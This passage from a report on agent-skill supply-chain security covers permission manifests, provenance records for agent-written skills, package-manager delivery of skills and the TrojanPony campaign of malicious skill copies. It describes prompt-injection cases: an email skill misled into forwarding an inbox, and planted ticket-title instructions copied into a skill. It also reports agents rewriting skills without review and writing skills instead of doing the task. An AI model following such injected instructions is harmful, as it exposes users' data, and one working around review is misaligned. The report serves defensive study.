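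A host also needs to check which version of a skill it is running. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) describes ClosureBound, which checks whether the code in use, including all its dependencies, is the code someone granted the permission for. If a package that collect.py uses changes after approval, that approval shouldn't cover the new version.

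### Harmful use of a permission the skill needs

The email attack succeeded because a permission covers a type of action, not its purpose. A narrower permission could prevent the database wipe in OWASP's example because reading records and deleting them are different operations, whereas emailing a colleague and emailing a thief are the same operation.

*SkillScope* (May 2026) therefore checks that the user's current task both permits and requires each sensitive action. If the user asked for a reply to one customer, forwarding the whole inbox would fail both tests. But a person or a program has to interpret the request. "Deal with my inbox" could reasonably include forwarding a few messages, and the attacker's phrase "for monitoring" is meant to make forwarding the rest look like part of the task.

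VIGIL, another system, relies on fixed rules about the order of actions, their details and where data goes, according to *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*. Such a rule could stop a skill from sending anything out after it reads a password. It would produce the same result every time, but someone has to think of the rule first. It also would not help with the emails, since an email skill has to read messages and send them.

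### Broad requests and approval fatigue

Phone app developers often requested permissions they didn't need, and not always out of malice. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) examined 940 Android apps and found that about a third had unnecessary permissions, partly because the documentation was poor. Skill authors also have an incentive to request too much, because a missing permission breaks the skill while an extra one usually goes unnoticed.

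Users didn't catch the excess permissions. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions screen when they installed an app. In an online survey, only 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the whole list at installation, and a user who objected to one permission could only reject the app. Since 2015, Android has asked for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them, which gives the user more context. SkillGuard's prompts follow this later design.

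Agents make the problem worse because they act so often. About 80% of the permissions that Pan and colleagues found in real skills were at the dangerous or system level. The two most common were running source code and reading files, both classed as dangerous. SkillManifestGen marks every permission as "confirm" by default. With an average of seven or eight permissions per skill, a user with a few skills could face dozens of prompts in a session, nearly all for harmless actions. In an internal example from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 agent actions would have interrupted the user, and an automatic reviewer rejected only 7 of those.

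People who see many harmless permission prompts learn to approve the next one. Allowing an action for the whole session reduces prompts but also permits later uses that the user never sees. Codex's developers took the simpler course of removing prompts that added no protection. According to *fix(core): skip exec approval for permissionless skill scripts*, Codex stopped asking about scripts that requested no extra access, because they already ran in the session's existing sandbox.

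grith's answer is a separate limit, set by the user or employer, that no manifest can exceed. Such a limit holds however tired the user is.

### The case for manifests

The attacks that SkillGuard stopped are a good argument for manifests, because stopping them didn't depend on the user's attention. SkillGuard blocked file_backup.py because a document editor's manifest didn't include uploads, so nobody had to judge whether the script was malicious. A scanner would have had to decide whether an upload called a backup was suspicious.

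A manifest also makes changes easier to see. If a thief releases a harmful v1.4.0 of release-notes that sends data to a new website, an enforcing host will block it unless the thief adds the website to the manifest. The host can show the user that one-line addition before installing the update, and a reviewer is much more likely to notice it than a changed address in the middle of a script. Honest authors could use the same comparison as a test. grith suggests that a release should fail if the skill's observed behaviour widens without a reviewed, matching change to its manifest.

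Today a user who wants to sandbox collect.py has to work out which folders and hosts it needs. A manifest could also supply those settings for each skill, and the sandbox would then enforce the limits regardless of what a model predicted the script would do.

Hosts need to agree on a format for any of this to work across them. OWASP warns that permissions disappear when people move a skill to a host that doesn't support them, and offers a browser tool that compares two manifests and highlights what was lost. Pan and colleagues say that moving SkillGuard to another host requires only a new table matching the host's tools to SkillGuard's permissions, provided that the host has suitable hooks.

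The benefit of enforcement varies greatly between skills. A narrow skill like release-notes needs access to only one project, two programs and one website, so its manifest excludes almost anything a thief would want. A skill that manages a person's email is harder to protect this way, because its manifest has to permit the access a thief would want.

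## During 2026: recording whether a person or an agent wrote a skill

A permission manifest limits what a skill can do, and a signature links it to a publisher, but neither records who wrote the instructions. An agent may well have written them. Nous Research's *Skills System* describes how the company's host, Hermes Agent, asks its model to save a skill after it works out how to do a task worth repeating, finds a way past errors, or is corrected by the user. For example, an agent that has just helped with a software release might write a skill for release notes.

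Nobody knows how many shared skills began this way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, found explicit signs of AI generation in 14.4% of 138,133 public skills. They consider this a lower bound, because many generated files have no marker. Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026), in *GitSkills*, collected 3.8 million skill files from GitHub in July. They list the number that agents create or maintain as an open research question.

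It is useful to know whether a person or an agent wrote a skill, because a skill written by an agent may have reached a registry without any person reading it, and an agent can't take responsibility for its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues consider human-written skills easier to validate and easier to hold someone accountable for.

### Four facts about one skill

"Who wrote it?" can mean who composed, edited or approved the text, or whose account was used to publish it. Suppose an agent drafts a skill called release-notes. Amina, a developer on example-team, rewrites two steps, her colleague Jonas reads and approves the result, and the team publishes it from its shared account. The label "by example-team" leaves out the agent, and "AI-generated" leaves out Amina and Jonas.

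Adding one line to a skill can change what an agent does. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested old and new versions of real skills on requests designed to need a newly added rule. The new version of one note-taking skill told the agent to read an index file. With the old version, none of 80 answers from 16 models named that file, but 43 did with the new one. Across all the rules tested on these models, adding a rule raised compliance by an average of 41 percentage points. Whoever adds one line to release-notes could therefore be responsible for much of what the skill does.

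### How Hermes Agent marks its own skills

Hermes has a `created_by` field, which looks like an authorship label. The value is `agent` if the agent created the skill during a background review, which happens about every ten turns. It is `learn` if the agent wrote the skill in a conversation because the user wanted one. The field has no value for hand-written skills and for some older skills of unknown origin.

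But Nous Research's *Curator* calls the field "a policy flag, not a provenance claim". Hermes' maintenance program, the curator, uses it to determine which unused skills it may archive. If a user puts a hand-written skill under the curator's management, Hermes changes the field to `agent`. In the documentation's sample library, the curator manages 43 skills and leaves 112 alone, 78 of which the agent created in conversations. Counting only the skills marked `agent` would miss those 78.

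The background review can also rewrite skills it didn't create, including hand-written ones and ones from a registry. Hermes sets the `agent` marker when the review creates a skill, not when it edits one. A skill that the user started could end up mostly written by the agent, and `created_by` wouldn't show it.

Hermes keeps a better history in a separate ledger. Each entry records the actor (the curator, the agent or the user), the action, the session if known, and the SHA-256 hash of each affected file before and after the change. For release-notes, the ledger could show that the agent created SKILL.md on Monday and the background review changed it on Friday.

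The ledger mainly helps users undo mistakes, and it has gaps that would matter to a stranger. It records only changes made through Hermes, so it would miss Amina's edits in a text editor. Hermes makes a change even if it can't record it in the ledger, and it normally discards the oldest entries if the ledger file stays above 5 MB. Users can also turn the ledger off.

By default, Nous Research's Hermes agent can write skills without asking. Users can turn on an approval setting, which makes Hermes hold each proposed change until someone approves or rejects it. They can compare the old and new text first, but they can also approve all pending changes at once. The documented ledger fields don't include an approver, so a later reader may not be able to tell whether a person approved a change. A separate scanner checks agent-written skills for dangerous patterns.

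### Commit labels and Agent Trace

If a skill is in a Git repository, its commit history may name an agent. Some coding agents add a co-author line to the message that describes a change:

```
Look up ticket titles in the tracker

Co-authored-by: Example Agent <agent@example.com>
```

Wang and colleagues searched 6,957 commits that revised skills for such co-author lines, other tool signatures and bot accounts. They found at least one in 37.6% of these commits, compared with 40.5% of the other commits in the study. Agents therefore seem to help with skills about as often as with the rest of a project. The count includes bots that may not use AI and misses agents that left no trace. A co-author line is ordinary text that anyone can add or delete, and it doesn't show which parts the agent wrote.

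Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a more detailed format. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, published version 0.1.0 in January as a request for comments. The format is for code, but it could also describe a SKILL.md file.

| Part of the record | What it contains | Required? |
| - | - | - |
| Identification | The format's version, a unique ID and the time | Yes |
| Version control | The system, such as Git, and the commit | No |
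| Tool | The name and version of the program that made the record | No |
| Files | Each file's path and the conversations that contributed to it | Yes |
| Conversation | Links to the conversation and related material | No |
| Contributor | `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`, and optionally the model | No |
| Line range | The first and last lines, and optionally a hash of the text | Yes, except the hash |
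| Metadata | Anything else a vendor wants to add | No |

A record can be valid without naming any contributor. The `mixed` type covers both an agent's draft that a person corrected and a person's draft that an agent corrected, so a reader can't tell which happened. Cursor deliberately leaves out legal ownership and any judgment of quality, and the format has no field for a reviewer or signature.

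The format's sample hashes use MurmurHash3, a fast method that can help find text after it moves within a file. It isn't designed to stop an attacker from making different text with the same hash, so it can't replace SHA-256 for detecting tampering. The specification's schema also requires a two-part version number, such as 1.0, so it would reject the specification's own examples, which use 0.1.0.

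Some developers have adopted the format. *Module trace* documents support for it in the coding agent VT Code, and *agent-trace CLI* describes a tool that records changes by agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. In April, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams and put the format in its "Assess" category (*Agent Trace*, 2026). Another tool, *agentdiff*, signs a record for each commit, listing the agent, model, line ranges and part of the prompt. No skill registry is known to require any of these records.

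Software projects also use in-toto, a general format for attaching claims about software to a file's hash. SLSA, a set of supply-chain standards, defines a common in-toto claim about how a build system produced a file. That helps with compiled programs, but a skill usually has nothing to build, and SLSA's build record doesn't identify who wrote the source text. A publisher could define an in-toto claim about authorship, but other hosts would have to agree on what its fields mean.

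### A sample record for release-notes

No host is known to record all four facts about a skill. A proposed record for release-notes might look like this:

```
skill: release-notes
version: 1.3.0
content_hash: "sha256:7ac4e1..."
composed_by:
  type: ai
  host: Hermes Agent
  model: example/model-4
  draft_hash: "sha256:2b90d7..."
source_task:
  summary: "Wrote the announcement for version 2.8"
  session: "20261112-a41"
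edits:
  - by: amina
    type: human
    changed: [SKILL.md]
review:
  by: jonas
  read: [SKILL.md, scripts/collect.py]
  approved_hash: "sha256:7ac4e1..."
published_by: example-team
signer: example-team
signature: "ed25519:..."
```

The agent's draft and the published skill have different hashes because Amina edited the text before publication. The approved hash matches the published one, so Jonas's approval applies to the version that users install.

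The record has to be in a file that the content hash excludes. It contains a session number instead of the conversation, which might include customer data or passwords. The team can look up the session if something goes wrong, but outsiders have to trust the summary.

### What the record can prove

The team's signature covers the whole record but doesn't independently confirm what the team wrote about Amina, Jonas or the agent. Better evidence is available for some of these facts than for others.

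| Claim | Best available evidence | What could still be wrong |
| - | - | - |
| The agent composed the draft | The host's signature on the draft's hash | The user may have dictated the text |
| Amina edited it | Her signature on the commit with the changes | Another agent may have made the changes for her |
| Jonas approved it | His own signature on the final hash | He may not have read it carefully |
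| example-team published it | The registry's record of the upload | Somebody may have stolen the account |

The host can sign what the agent writes because it controls how the agent writes. In Hermes, the model creates and changes skills through the `skill_manage` tool. A host could hash the text as the model submits it, then sign the hash together with the model's name and the session number. This would be strong evidence that the model submitted the text if the host ran on a company's servers and users couldn't reach the key. If the host ran on Amina's own computer, she could produce a false signed record by altering the host or copying the key.

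Even a genuine host signature shows only that the agent saved the file, not that it composed the text. Amina could give the agent her own instructions and ask it to save them unchanged.

A human author has no equivalent evidence. Amina can paste an agent's text into an editor and sign it with her own key, and the signature will be valid. Recording her keystrokes wouldn't prove she wrote the text, because she could retype what the agent produced. A signed "human-written" label is therefore only Amina's promise. It may have some value, since the signature would make it hard for her to deny making the promise if someone later found the agent's session.

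Whether publishers label skills honestly also depends on how people use the labels. If a registry ranked agent-written skills lower, publishers who disclosed an agent's help would lose out to those who didn't, and would have a reason to remove the labels. A missing label should therefore mean that the author is unknown, not that a person wrote the skill.

### Records lost through copying

Most of these records don't stay with a skill when people share it. Destefanis and colleagues found that 50.5% of the files in their collection were exact copies of another file. People often reuse a skill by copying its folder into another project, which leaves the old project's commit history behind. It also leaves behind Hermes' ledger and `created_by` field, which are outside the skill's folder. The agent-trace command-line tool stores its records in the user's home folder and can share them as Git notes,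 but a copy of the skill's folder includes neither the records nor the notes.

These losses limit what researchers can find out. Destefanis and colleagues collected commit histories for only one copy of each distinct file, and they don't assume it was the original. The first commit may therefore be by someone who copied the skill rather than by its author.

Provenance information inside SKILL.md travels with the copy, but many skills have none, and people sometimes delete it. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) found in *From Registry to Repository* that only 13% of 13,206 software-engineering skills from skills.sh had a metadata field, which can hold an author's name. They also matched 3,709 skills in other GitHub projects to originals on skills.sh, and most were nearly identical. Of 188 altered copies they studied closely, 33 had changes to information about origin or distribution, often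 because the new owner had removed a licence or authorship claim.

GitHub's installer adds a skill's source to SKILL.md, but its publishing command removes that information. GitHub offers an option that deletes it from the publisher's files automatically. Removing the source makes sense because a modified copy shouldn't appear to come straight from the original repository, but it also removes the link to the earlier version unless the new publisher credits it elsewhere. A separate "derived from" field could preserve the link without confusing the two publishers.

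Copies also miss later corrections. Gao and colleagues found 1,295 reused skills that nobody had changed after copying them, and 40.2% of the originals had changed since. If example-team found that its agent had written a dangerous instruction into release-notes, many people with copies might never receive the fix or know whom to ask about it.

A signed record inside the skill's folder would survive an ordinary copy, and the hash in the record would show whether the skill still matched it. After any edit, the record would describe only the old version, so the new editor would have to add and sign another entry. A dishonest editor could delete the whole record.

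### Recognising an agent's writing

Without a record, readers might try to judge authorship from the text. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures whether skills help agents, runs an AI-text detector on the task instructions that people submit and also requires a human label. Its "human-authored" label allows for mixed authorship, because it accepts instructions that a language model helped to polish as long as a person is responsible for the final wording.

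Skills seem especially hard to classify by style, because the format encourages both people and agents to write short commands under standard headings. Destefanis and colleagues suggest that increasingly formulaic skills could be a sign of an emerging genre, but may also reflect more machine authorship. There is no known published error rate for AI-text detectors on SKILL.md files, so a registry would have little basis for using a detector to accuse a publisher of lying.

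A skill's activity record doesn't show who wrote it either. Nous Research points out that an agent that has edited a skill thousands of times maintains it but may not have written it. Hermes therefore requires users to hand over unmarked skills themselves, because a wrong automatic guess could eventually lead to a person's skill being archived.

### Whether agent-written skills are worse

The best-known evidence against agent-written skills comes from SkillsBench. The researchers tested agents on 87 tasks, first without skills and then with curated skills from contributors. In three of the set-ups, they also asked the agent to write its own skills before attempting each task.

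| Host and model | Tasks passed without skills | Change with the agent's own skills | Change with curated skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

The agents would have done better without the skills they wrote. An earlier version of the benchmark, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found a loss of only 1.3 points. *SkillsBench* attributes the current losses to three problems. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, and sometimes it wrote skills instead of working on the task. The third problem, the only one that concerns the quality of the text, is that the agent sometimes used skills that contained confidently stated mistakes.

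The two sets of skills in the test also differed in more than who wrote them. The curated skills came from public repositories or from contributors' earlier experience, and each submission had at least one 30-minute review. The agents had to write theirs before trying the task. The AI-text detector checked the task instructions, not the skills, so some curated skills could include text written by an agent.

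*MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) presents a system in which agents create, test and manage their own skills. On the SkillLearnBench benchmark, agents did better with these skills than with none, but worse than with human-written ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the 19,857 skills with AI markers had an average of 3.23 defects, against 2.34 for the rest of their sample. Safety defects, such as saved passwords or commands that skip safety checks, appeared in 18.9% of the marked skills and 8.2% of the others.

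Zhang and colleagues caution against concluding that agents write worse skills. Careless authors may be more likely to leave a marker in place, and some platforms add one automatically. The unmarked group must also include many agent-written skills. The defect counts come from pattern rules, and nobody manually checked how often the safety rules were right. It seems plausible, as they guess, that people solve a problem in a conversation with an agent and then save the result as a skill, along with file paths and shortcuts that make sense only on their own computer. Cleaning up the text before sharing it could remove many of these defects, whoever wrote it.

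### Why review may matter more

That is a good argument for recording reviews first. A harmful command in release-notes does the same damage whether Amina or an agent wrote it, and a careful reviewer can catch it in either case. azlabs, a small developer blog, describes two agent-written skills that passed a security scan but were wrong. The agent had turned a one-off fix into a standing instruction, and a human reviewer noticed. This is only an anecdote, but a scanner that looks for attacks is unlikely to catch such a mistake.

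A review is also easier to verify than authorship. Jonas can sign the exact hash he approved. Users then have a person to contact and can check whether the skill has changed since. His signature doesn't prove that he read the skill carefully. If an agent proposes changes every few minutes, he may start approving them all without looking, as people do with permission prompts.

Authorship records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose an attacker put instructions in a ticket title, and the agent copied them into release-notes while saving what it had learned. The session number would let the team find every other skill the agent wrote or changed in that session. If the fault lay in a particular model, the model's name would let them find the other skills it wrote or changed. A registry that wants more than a signature from publishers should first ask for a reviewer's approval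 of the exact version. It should then ask for the host, model and session where an agent was involved, because a label of only "human" or "AI" would add little.

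## September to December 2026: skills delivered through ordinary package managers

From September 2026, several package managers, the programs developers use to install and update software, began to deliver skills as well. Their makers mainly wanted the instructions in each skill to match the software. *Delivering Skills in NuGet packages* (Lander, 2026) explains that new packages for Microsoft's .NET platform will always be newer than models' training data, and that a skill inside the package can supply the missing information.

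Suppose example-team also makes tracker-cli, a command-line program for its issue tracker, and ships the release-notes skill with it. If version 2.0 renames a command, an agent following an old copy of the skill will try to use a command that no longer exists. Anyone who installs the program and the skill together gets instructions for the right version.

This arrangement also has security benefits. People who already use tracker-cli have chosen to trust example-team, so they don't have to pick the genuine release-notes skill out of a public registry full of similar names. Package managers also usually keep a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash of each package so that the whole team installs the same ones. But each of the many packages in a typical project can now supply instructions to the agent.

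### What packslip signs

The developer of mise, a program that installs developer tools, announced packslip on 5 September. jdx.dev's *Introducing packslip* (2026) describes it as a signed manifest that software makers publish with each release. The standard skill header still has no field for a signature, and packslip gets around this by signing the release that the skill belongs to. A shortened manifest for tracker-cli might look like this:

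```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "tracker-cli-linux.tar.gz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "5e1b90..." }
  }],
  "predicate": {
    "project": "github.com/example-team/tracker-cli",
    "version": "2.0.0",
    "source": {
      "repo": "https://github.com/example-team/tracker-cli",
      "commit": "83d0fa..."
    },
    "resources": [{
      "kind": "skill",
      "name": "release-notes",
      "repo": "skills/release-notes"
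    }]
  }
}
```

The manifest contains a SHA-256 hash of the program's download, but for the skill it gives only a folder and the commit to fetch it from. The commit's identifier is a hash, so it still fixes the skill's text, as long as the installer receives the files from that commit. A publisher can also put the skill inside the program's download or release it as a separate signed file. According to mise's *Man pages, completions, and skills*, a separate file has to match its signed hash.

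The automated GitHub workflow that publishes the release normally signs it through Sigstore, using a certificate that identifies the repository and workflow instead of a person. The installer uses the project's name, github.com/example-team/tracker-cli, to determine which repository the signature must come from. Publishers who host releases on their own websites can sign with a conventional key, but users then have to get the public key from a source they trust.

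packslip's *Signed manifests for software releases* names six projects whose releases carry a packslip, including Helmfile and mise itself. A packslip doesn't have to include a skill, so this isn't a count of signed skills.

### How mise checks a release

mise's *Verification and policy* describes four groups of checks, which mise runs before it unpacks anything.

1. It checks the signature, the certificate and the public log entry against the expected repository, or against a key that the user has configured.
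2. It confirms that the manifest is for the project and version that the user requested.
3. It compares the signer with the one it accepted before and with the lockfile, and applies any minimum age for new releases.
4. It checks the hash and size of the download.

The comparison with earlier signers protects against some takeovers because mise records the repository's permanent GitHub ID as well as its name. If example-team deleted its repository and a stranger registered the same name, mise would reject the stranger's releases. npm fixed a related weakness in 2026. Nesbitt reports that npm had tied its trusted-publisher settings to a repository's name instead of its ID, and that it now cancels unvalidated settings after 48 hours.

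On a first install, mise has no earlier signer to compare with, so it accepts whichever repository holds the name at that moment. A team can share its lockfile to give new computers the same starting point. Publishers can also print a fingerprint of their signing identity next to the install command, and packslip's own installer can check it on the first install. This helps if the user gets the fingerprint from the real publisher's page.

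packslip also deals with old versions that have known flaws. A publisher can issue a signed list that withdraws them. mise rejects a list that has expired or is older than one it has already accepted, and it reports an error if the list disappears. An attacker therefore couldn't bring back a withdrawn version by serving last month's list to a computer that had seen the new one. For projects on GitHub, though, the list is optional.

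Users can also require an outside approval. For example, a company's security team can sign a list of the exact releases it has approved, and mise will hide all others from the company's developers. This is close to the signed review that would be most useful for skills, although the approver decides what to check. One approval is enough even if the user has named several approvers, so adding a second approver makes it easier for a release to pass. If one approver withdraws its approval, another's approval still counts.

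As jdx.dev acknowledges, a valid packslip identifies the publisher and ties the downloads to that publisher, but is not evidence that the program is harmless or that the skill's advice is sound. The manifest can also link to a record of how the program was built. According to mise's *packslip backend*, mise notes whether the link exists but doesn't fetch or check the record.

### From the download to the agent

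mise downloads a tool's skills when it installs the tool, but the agent doesn't see them until the user runs a second command, which links them into the agent's skill folder. Users can automate this step. An upgrade of tracker-cli then also replaces the instructions that the agent follows, whether or not anybody has read the new ones.

For teams that want to review changes, jdx.dev recommends keeping copies of the skills in Git and leaving automatic linking off. A reviewer can then compare the old and new instructions. The team has to refresh the copies itself after each upgrade, so it loses some of the convenience packslip was meant to provide.

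A tool can also generate its skill by running a command, which mise does not sandbox. This feature is off by default. Generated skills seem harder to review, because the command could print different text on different computers and a scanner has no fixed file to read.

### pnpm, vlt, Dart and NuGet

pnpm and vlt install JavaScript packages. Both can link the skills in those packages to an agent, but their makers emphasise different protections. pnpm's *Agent Skills* describes a feature, new in version 12.11.0, that links nothing until the user approves the package. vlt added skills in October, and Gooding (2026), in *vlt 1.5.0 Adds Agent Skills Management*, describes versions fixed by a lockfile and a filter for packages that the security firm Socket knows to be malicious. That filter can't stop a package that Socket hasn't yet identified.

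The Dart team released version 1.0 of its own tool on 8 September. According to Dart's *Skills CLI 1.0*, the tool looks for skills in the packages a project uses directly and lets the user choose among them. Later runs list only the skills that are new, updated, removed or previously skipped.

| | mise with packslip | pnpm | Dart's skills tool |
| - | - | - | - |
| Which version the agent gets | The one that matches the active version of the tool | The one in the installed package | The one in the project's version of the package |
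| What the user decides | Whether to link the tools' skills | Whether to approve the whole package | Which skills to install, or all of them |
| What happens after an update | The user links again, unless this is automatic | Approval carries over to the new version | The next run lists the changed skills |
| Role of signatures | mise requires a valid one | Approval doesn't depend on one | The announcement doesn't mention them |

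Dart's list of changes is useful, but it only identifies that a skill has changed and doesn't show the change itself. The Dart team also recommends a command that always runs the latest version of the skills tool, so a project that pins every package it uses may still run an unpinned installer. The tool can install anything from skills.sh too, which brings back all the problems of a public registry.

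Lockfiles in pnpm record a hash for each package, so pnpm can detect when a registry serves different files under the same version number. pnpm supports registries that replace the files of an existing version, but records each replacement's hash and revision number. Kochan's *pnpm 11.3* mentions two further lockfile checks, a minimum release age and a trust policy, which users can skip for a lockfile they already trust.

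npm's provenance statements can also cover skills in JavaScript packages. Each statement names the repository, commit and workflow that a package came from. Nesbitt explains that npm creates them by default for packages published through its trusted publishing system from supported services. The statement covers the whole package, so a user could trace its SKILL.md back to a commit, but it wouldn't show whether a person had read that commit.

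In December 2024, attackers published malicious releases of Ultralytics, a Python project. The first releases came out of the project's own workflow and had valid provenance statements. The attackers used a leaked access token to upload later releases, which had no statements. Investigators could therefore tell the two groups apart, but a user who checked for a valid statement would have accepted the first group.

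Lander reports that, even without skills, agents search the computer's store of downloaded NuGet packages on their own, read README files and write small programs to inspect a library. A hostile publisher therefore may not need a skill to put text in front of a model. Requiring approval for skills still matters because hosts present them to the model as instructions, but it doesn't control what agents read elsewhere in a package.

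### One approval for every later version

pnpm stores approvals in a project settings file. A developer who approves the skills in tracker-cli gets these lines:

```
permissions:
  tracker-cli:
    skills: true
```

The approval names the package, not the text the developer read, so it covers every skill in the package, in every later version. Suppose the developer read release-notes carefully in tracker-cli 2.0.0. If a thief then publishes 2.1.0 with a harmful collect.py and a second skill that nobody has seen, pnpm will link both after the update without asking again. A package can also hold a lot of text. Lander's example, a NuGet package called Markout, contains five skills with about 37 kilobytes of instructions in total.

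The lockfile delays the problem by keeping the project on 2.0.0 until somebody updates it. But an update that fixes a security flaw in the program may also contain new instructions for the agent. The developer can't install the fix without accepting the new instructions, except by withdrawing the approval and losing the skill.

Packages installed straight from Git raise a similar problem, because pnpm accepts approval by repository, without a commit hash. pnpm introduced these approvals for packages that run build scripts, and skills now use the same keys. In a workspace with several versions of one package, the highest version determines which skills the agent sees, so updating the package in one project can change the agent's instructions in other projects.

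The rule is reasonable because an attacker who controls tracker-cli can usually do harm through the program itself, and because developers would soon learn to approve everything if they were prompted for every version of every package. pnpm also keeps the list of approvals short by ignoring skills in packages that the project uses only indirectly.

A skill can still have more access than the library it ships with. The library may run only on a test server, while the skill steers an agent that has the developer's own credentials. A better compromise might be to store a hash of the approved skills and ask the developer to approve them again only when the hash changes. Many updates change only the library's code, so the developer would see far fewer prompts than if they had to approve each version.

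### The TrojanPony campaign

On 26 November, AIR, the security firm behind June's experiment with a swapped web page, disclosed a campaign it called TrojanPony. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises AIR's findings. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills such as ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies kept the originals' functions, so users had little reason to suspect them, but they also installed MopsStealer, a program that steals passwords and access keys from Windows computers.

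AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malicious files. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) gives the breakdown.

| Type of repository | Number |
| - | - |
| Forks (copies under other accounts) of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories connected with a fake PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI | 51 |
| Genuine repositories that the attacker had hijacked | 20 |
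| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

The total is a count of repositories, and nobody has published how many computers were infected. About 85% of the repositories were forks, which remained online after the attacker's original account was gone. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect that the attacker inflated the number to make them look popular.

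The malicious skills included a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with its developer's valid signature. The updater loaded a malicious file placed beside it. A check of the updater alone would have passed because nobody had altered it. The extra json.py beside collect.py exploits the same weakness.

skills.sh listed one of the malicious skills with three independent audits, all marked as passed. According to IT之家, nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026) reports that an infected copy was still there on Sunday 29 November, three days after AIR's disclosure.

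Most of the coverage repeats AIR's account, as in *TrojanPony Campaign Uses Notepad++ Updater to Spread MopsStealer* (Ahmed, 2026) and *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn). Evidence for the malware itself is stronger. The abuse.ch project tracks it under the same name, and on 7 December *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026) described a much larger set of repositories that Socket had mapped. This evidence makes AIR's general account more credible, but it doesn't independently confirm the count of malicious skills or the three passed audits.

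#### What the defences would have caught

For someone who installed one of these copies for the first time, the defences would probably have performed as follows.

| Defence | Likely result |
| - | - |
| Scanner | Three audits passed one copy, but a rule against Windows programs in skill folders would have raised an alarm |
| Formal check | It might have reported an undeclared program, but a tool that reads only scripts couldn't have said what the program did |
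| Lockfile or pin | It would have recorded the malicious copy as the approved version |
| Publisher's signature | It would have failed if the user insisted on the original author, and passed if the user accepted the attacker's own signature |
| Enforced permission manifest | It could have blocked the bundled program, unless the attacker had declared it or it started outside the host |
| Sandbox | It could have limited the theft, if the user had turned one on and the program ran inside it |
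| Authorship record | It wouldn't have helped, because the attacker could have written anything in it |

The campaign targeted Windows, where Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user installs a Linux environment. One of the copies also started its bundled program during installation, so a host that checks only what an agent does with an installed skill could have checked too late.

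Shipping skills with ordinary software would have helped users who already had the program a skill belonged to, because they wouldn't have searched for the skill by name. It helps less with skills that give general coding advice, which don't belong to any program. pnpm allows packages that contain only skills, so an attacker could publish a look-alike package instead of a look-alike repository.

The 20 hijacked repositories are a harder case because they belonged to a real developer and the attacker changed them with a stolen access token, so a user who checked the account name would have seen the right one. If these projects had used packslip, mise would have refused an update signed by a workflow the attacker had added, at least for existing users. But it would have accepted an update signed by the usual workflow even if the attacker had edited that workflow, because mise compares the workflow's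 location in the repository, not its contents.

### Lockfiles with a waiting period

Reports of a campaign that spread through cloned skills prompted Workloft to build a lockfile of 60 hashes that it checks every morning. Alfred and Bob prefer this to another scanner because attackers can reword their text to look harmless, but rewording can't make a changed file match its recorded hash.

The team also added three warning labels, for names within one or two characters of a popular skill's name, Windows programs inside a skill, and text that uses a Git access token. The Windows program label would have matched the TrojanPony copies. The labels are noisy, since nine of Workloft's 60 trusted items would trigger at least one if they arrived as new, mostly because their documentation mentions a token. They don't create extra alerts, because they appear only when a hash has already changed or a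 new item has arrived.

Workloft's 14-day wait delays only the approval of a changed item, because the check sends an alert but never blocks anything. An agent can keep using an altered skill during those two weeks unless someone acts on the alert.

mise puts its delay before installation. By default, it waits 24 hours before it chooses a new release, and it takes the release's age from the public log, so a thief can't shorten the wait by typing an earlier date. The delay doesn't apply if the user asks for an exact version or if the lockfile already contains it.

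None of this shows that the first installed version was safe. Workloft's lockfile used whatever was already on the computer as its baseline. If one of the 60 items had been malicious, its hash would have matched every morning, and the first alert might have come when somebody replaced it with a clean copy. The 14-day rule would then have delayed approval of that copy.

A waiting period before the first install would help only if somebody discovered the attack in time. That is plausible when an attacker hijacks a popular package and many users notice odd behaviour within hours. TrojanPony's copies worked as promised, and AIR disclosed the campaign almost four months or more after it began in July. Someone who found an early copy and waited the full 14 days would still have installed it.
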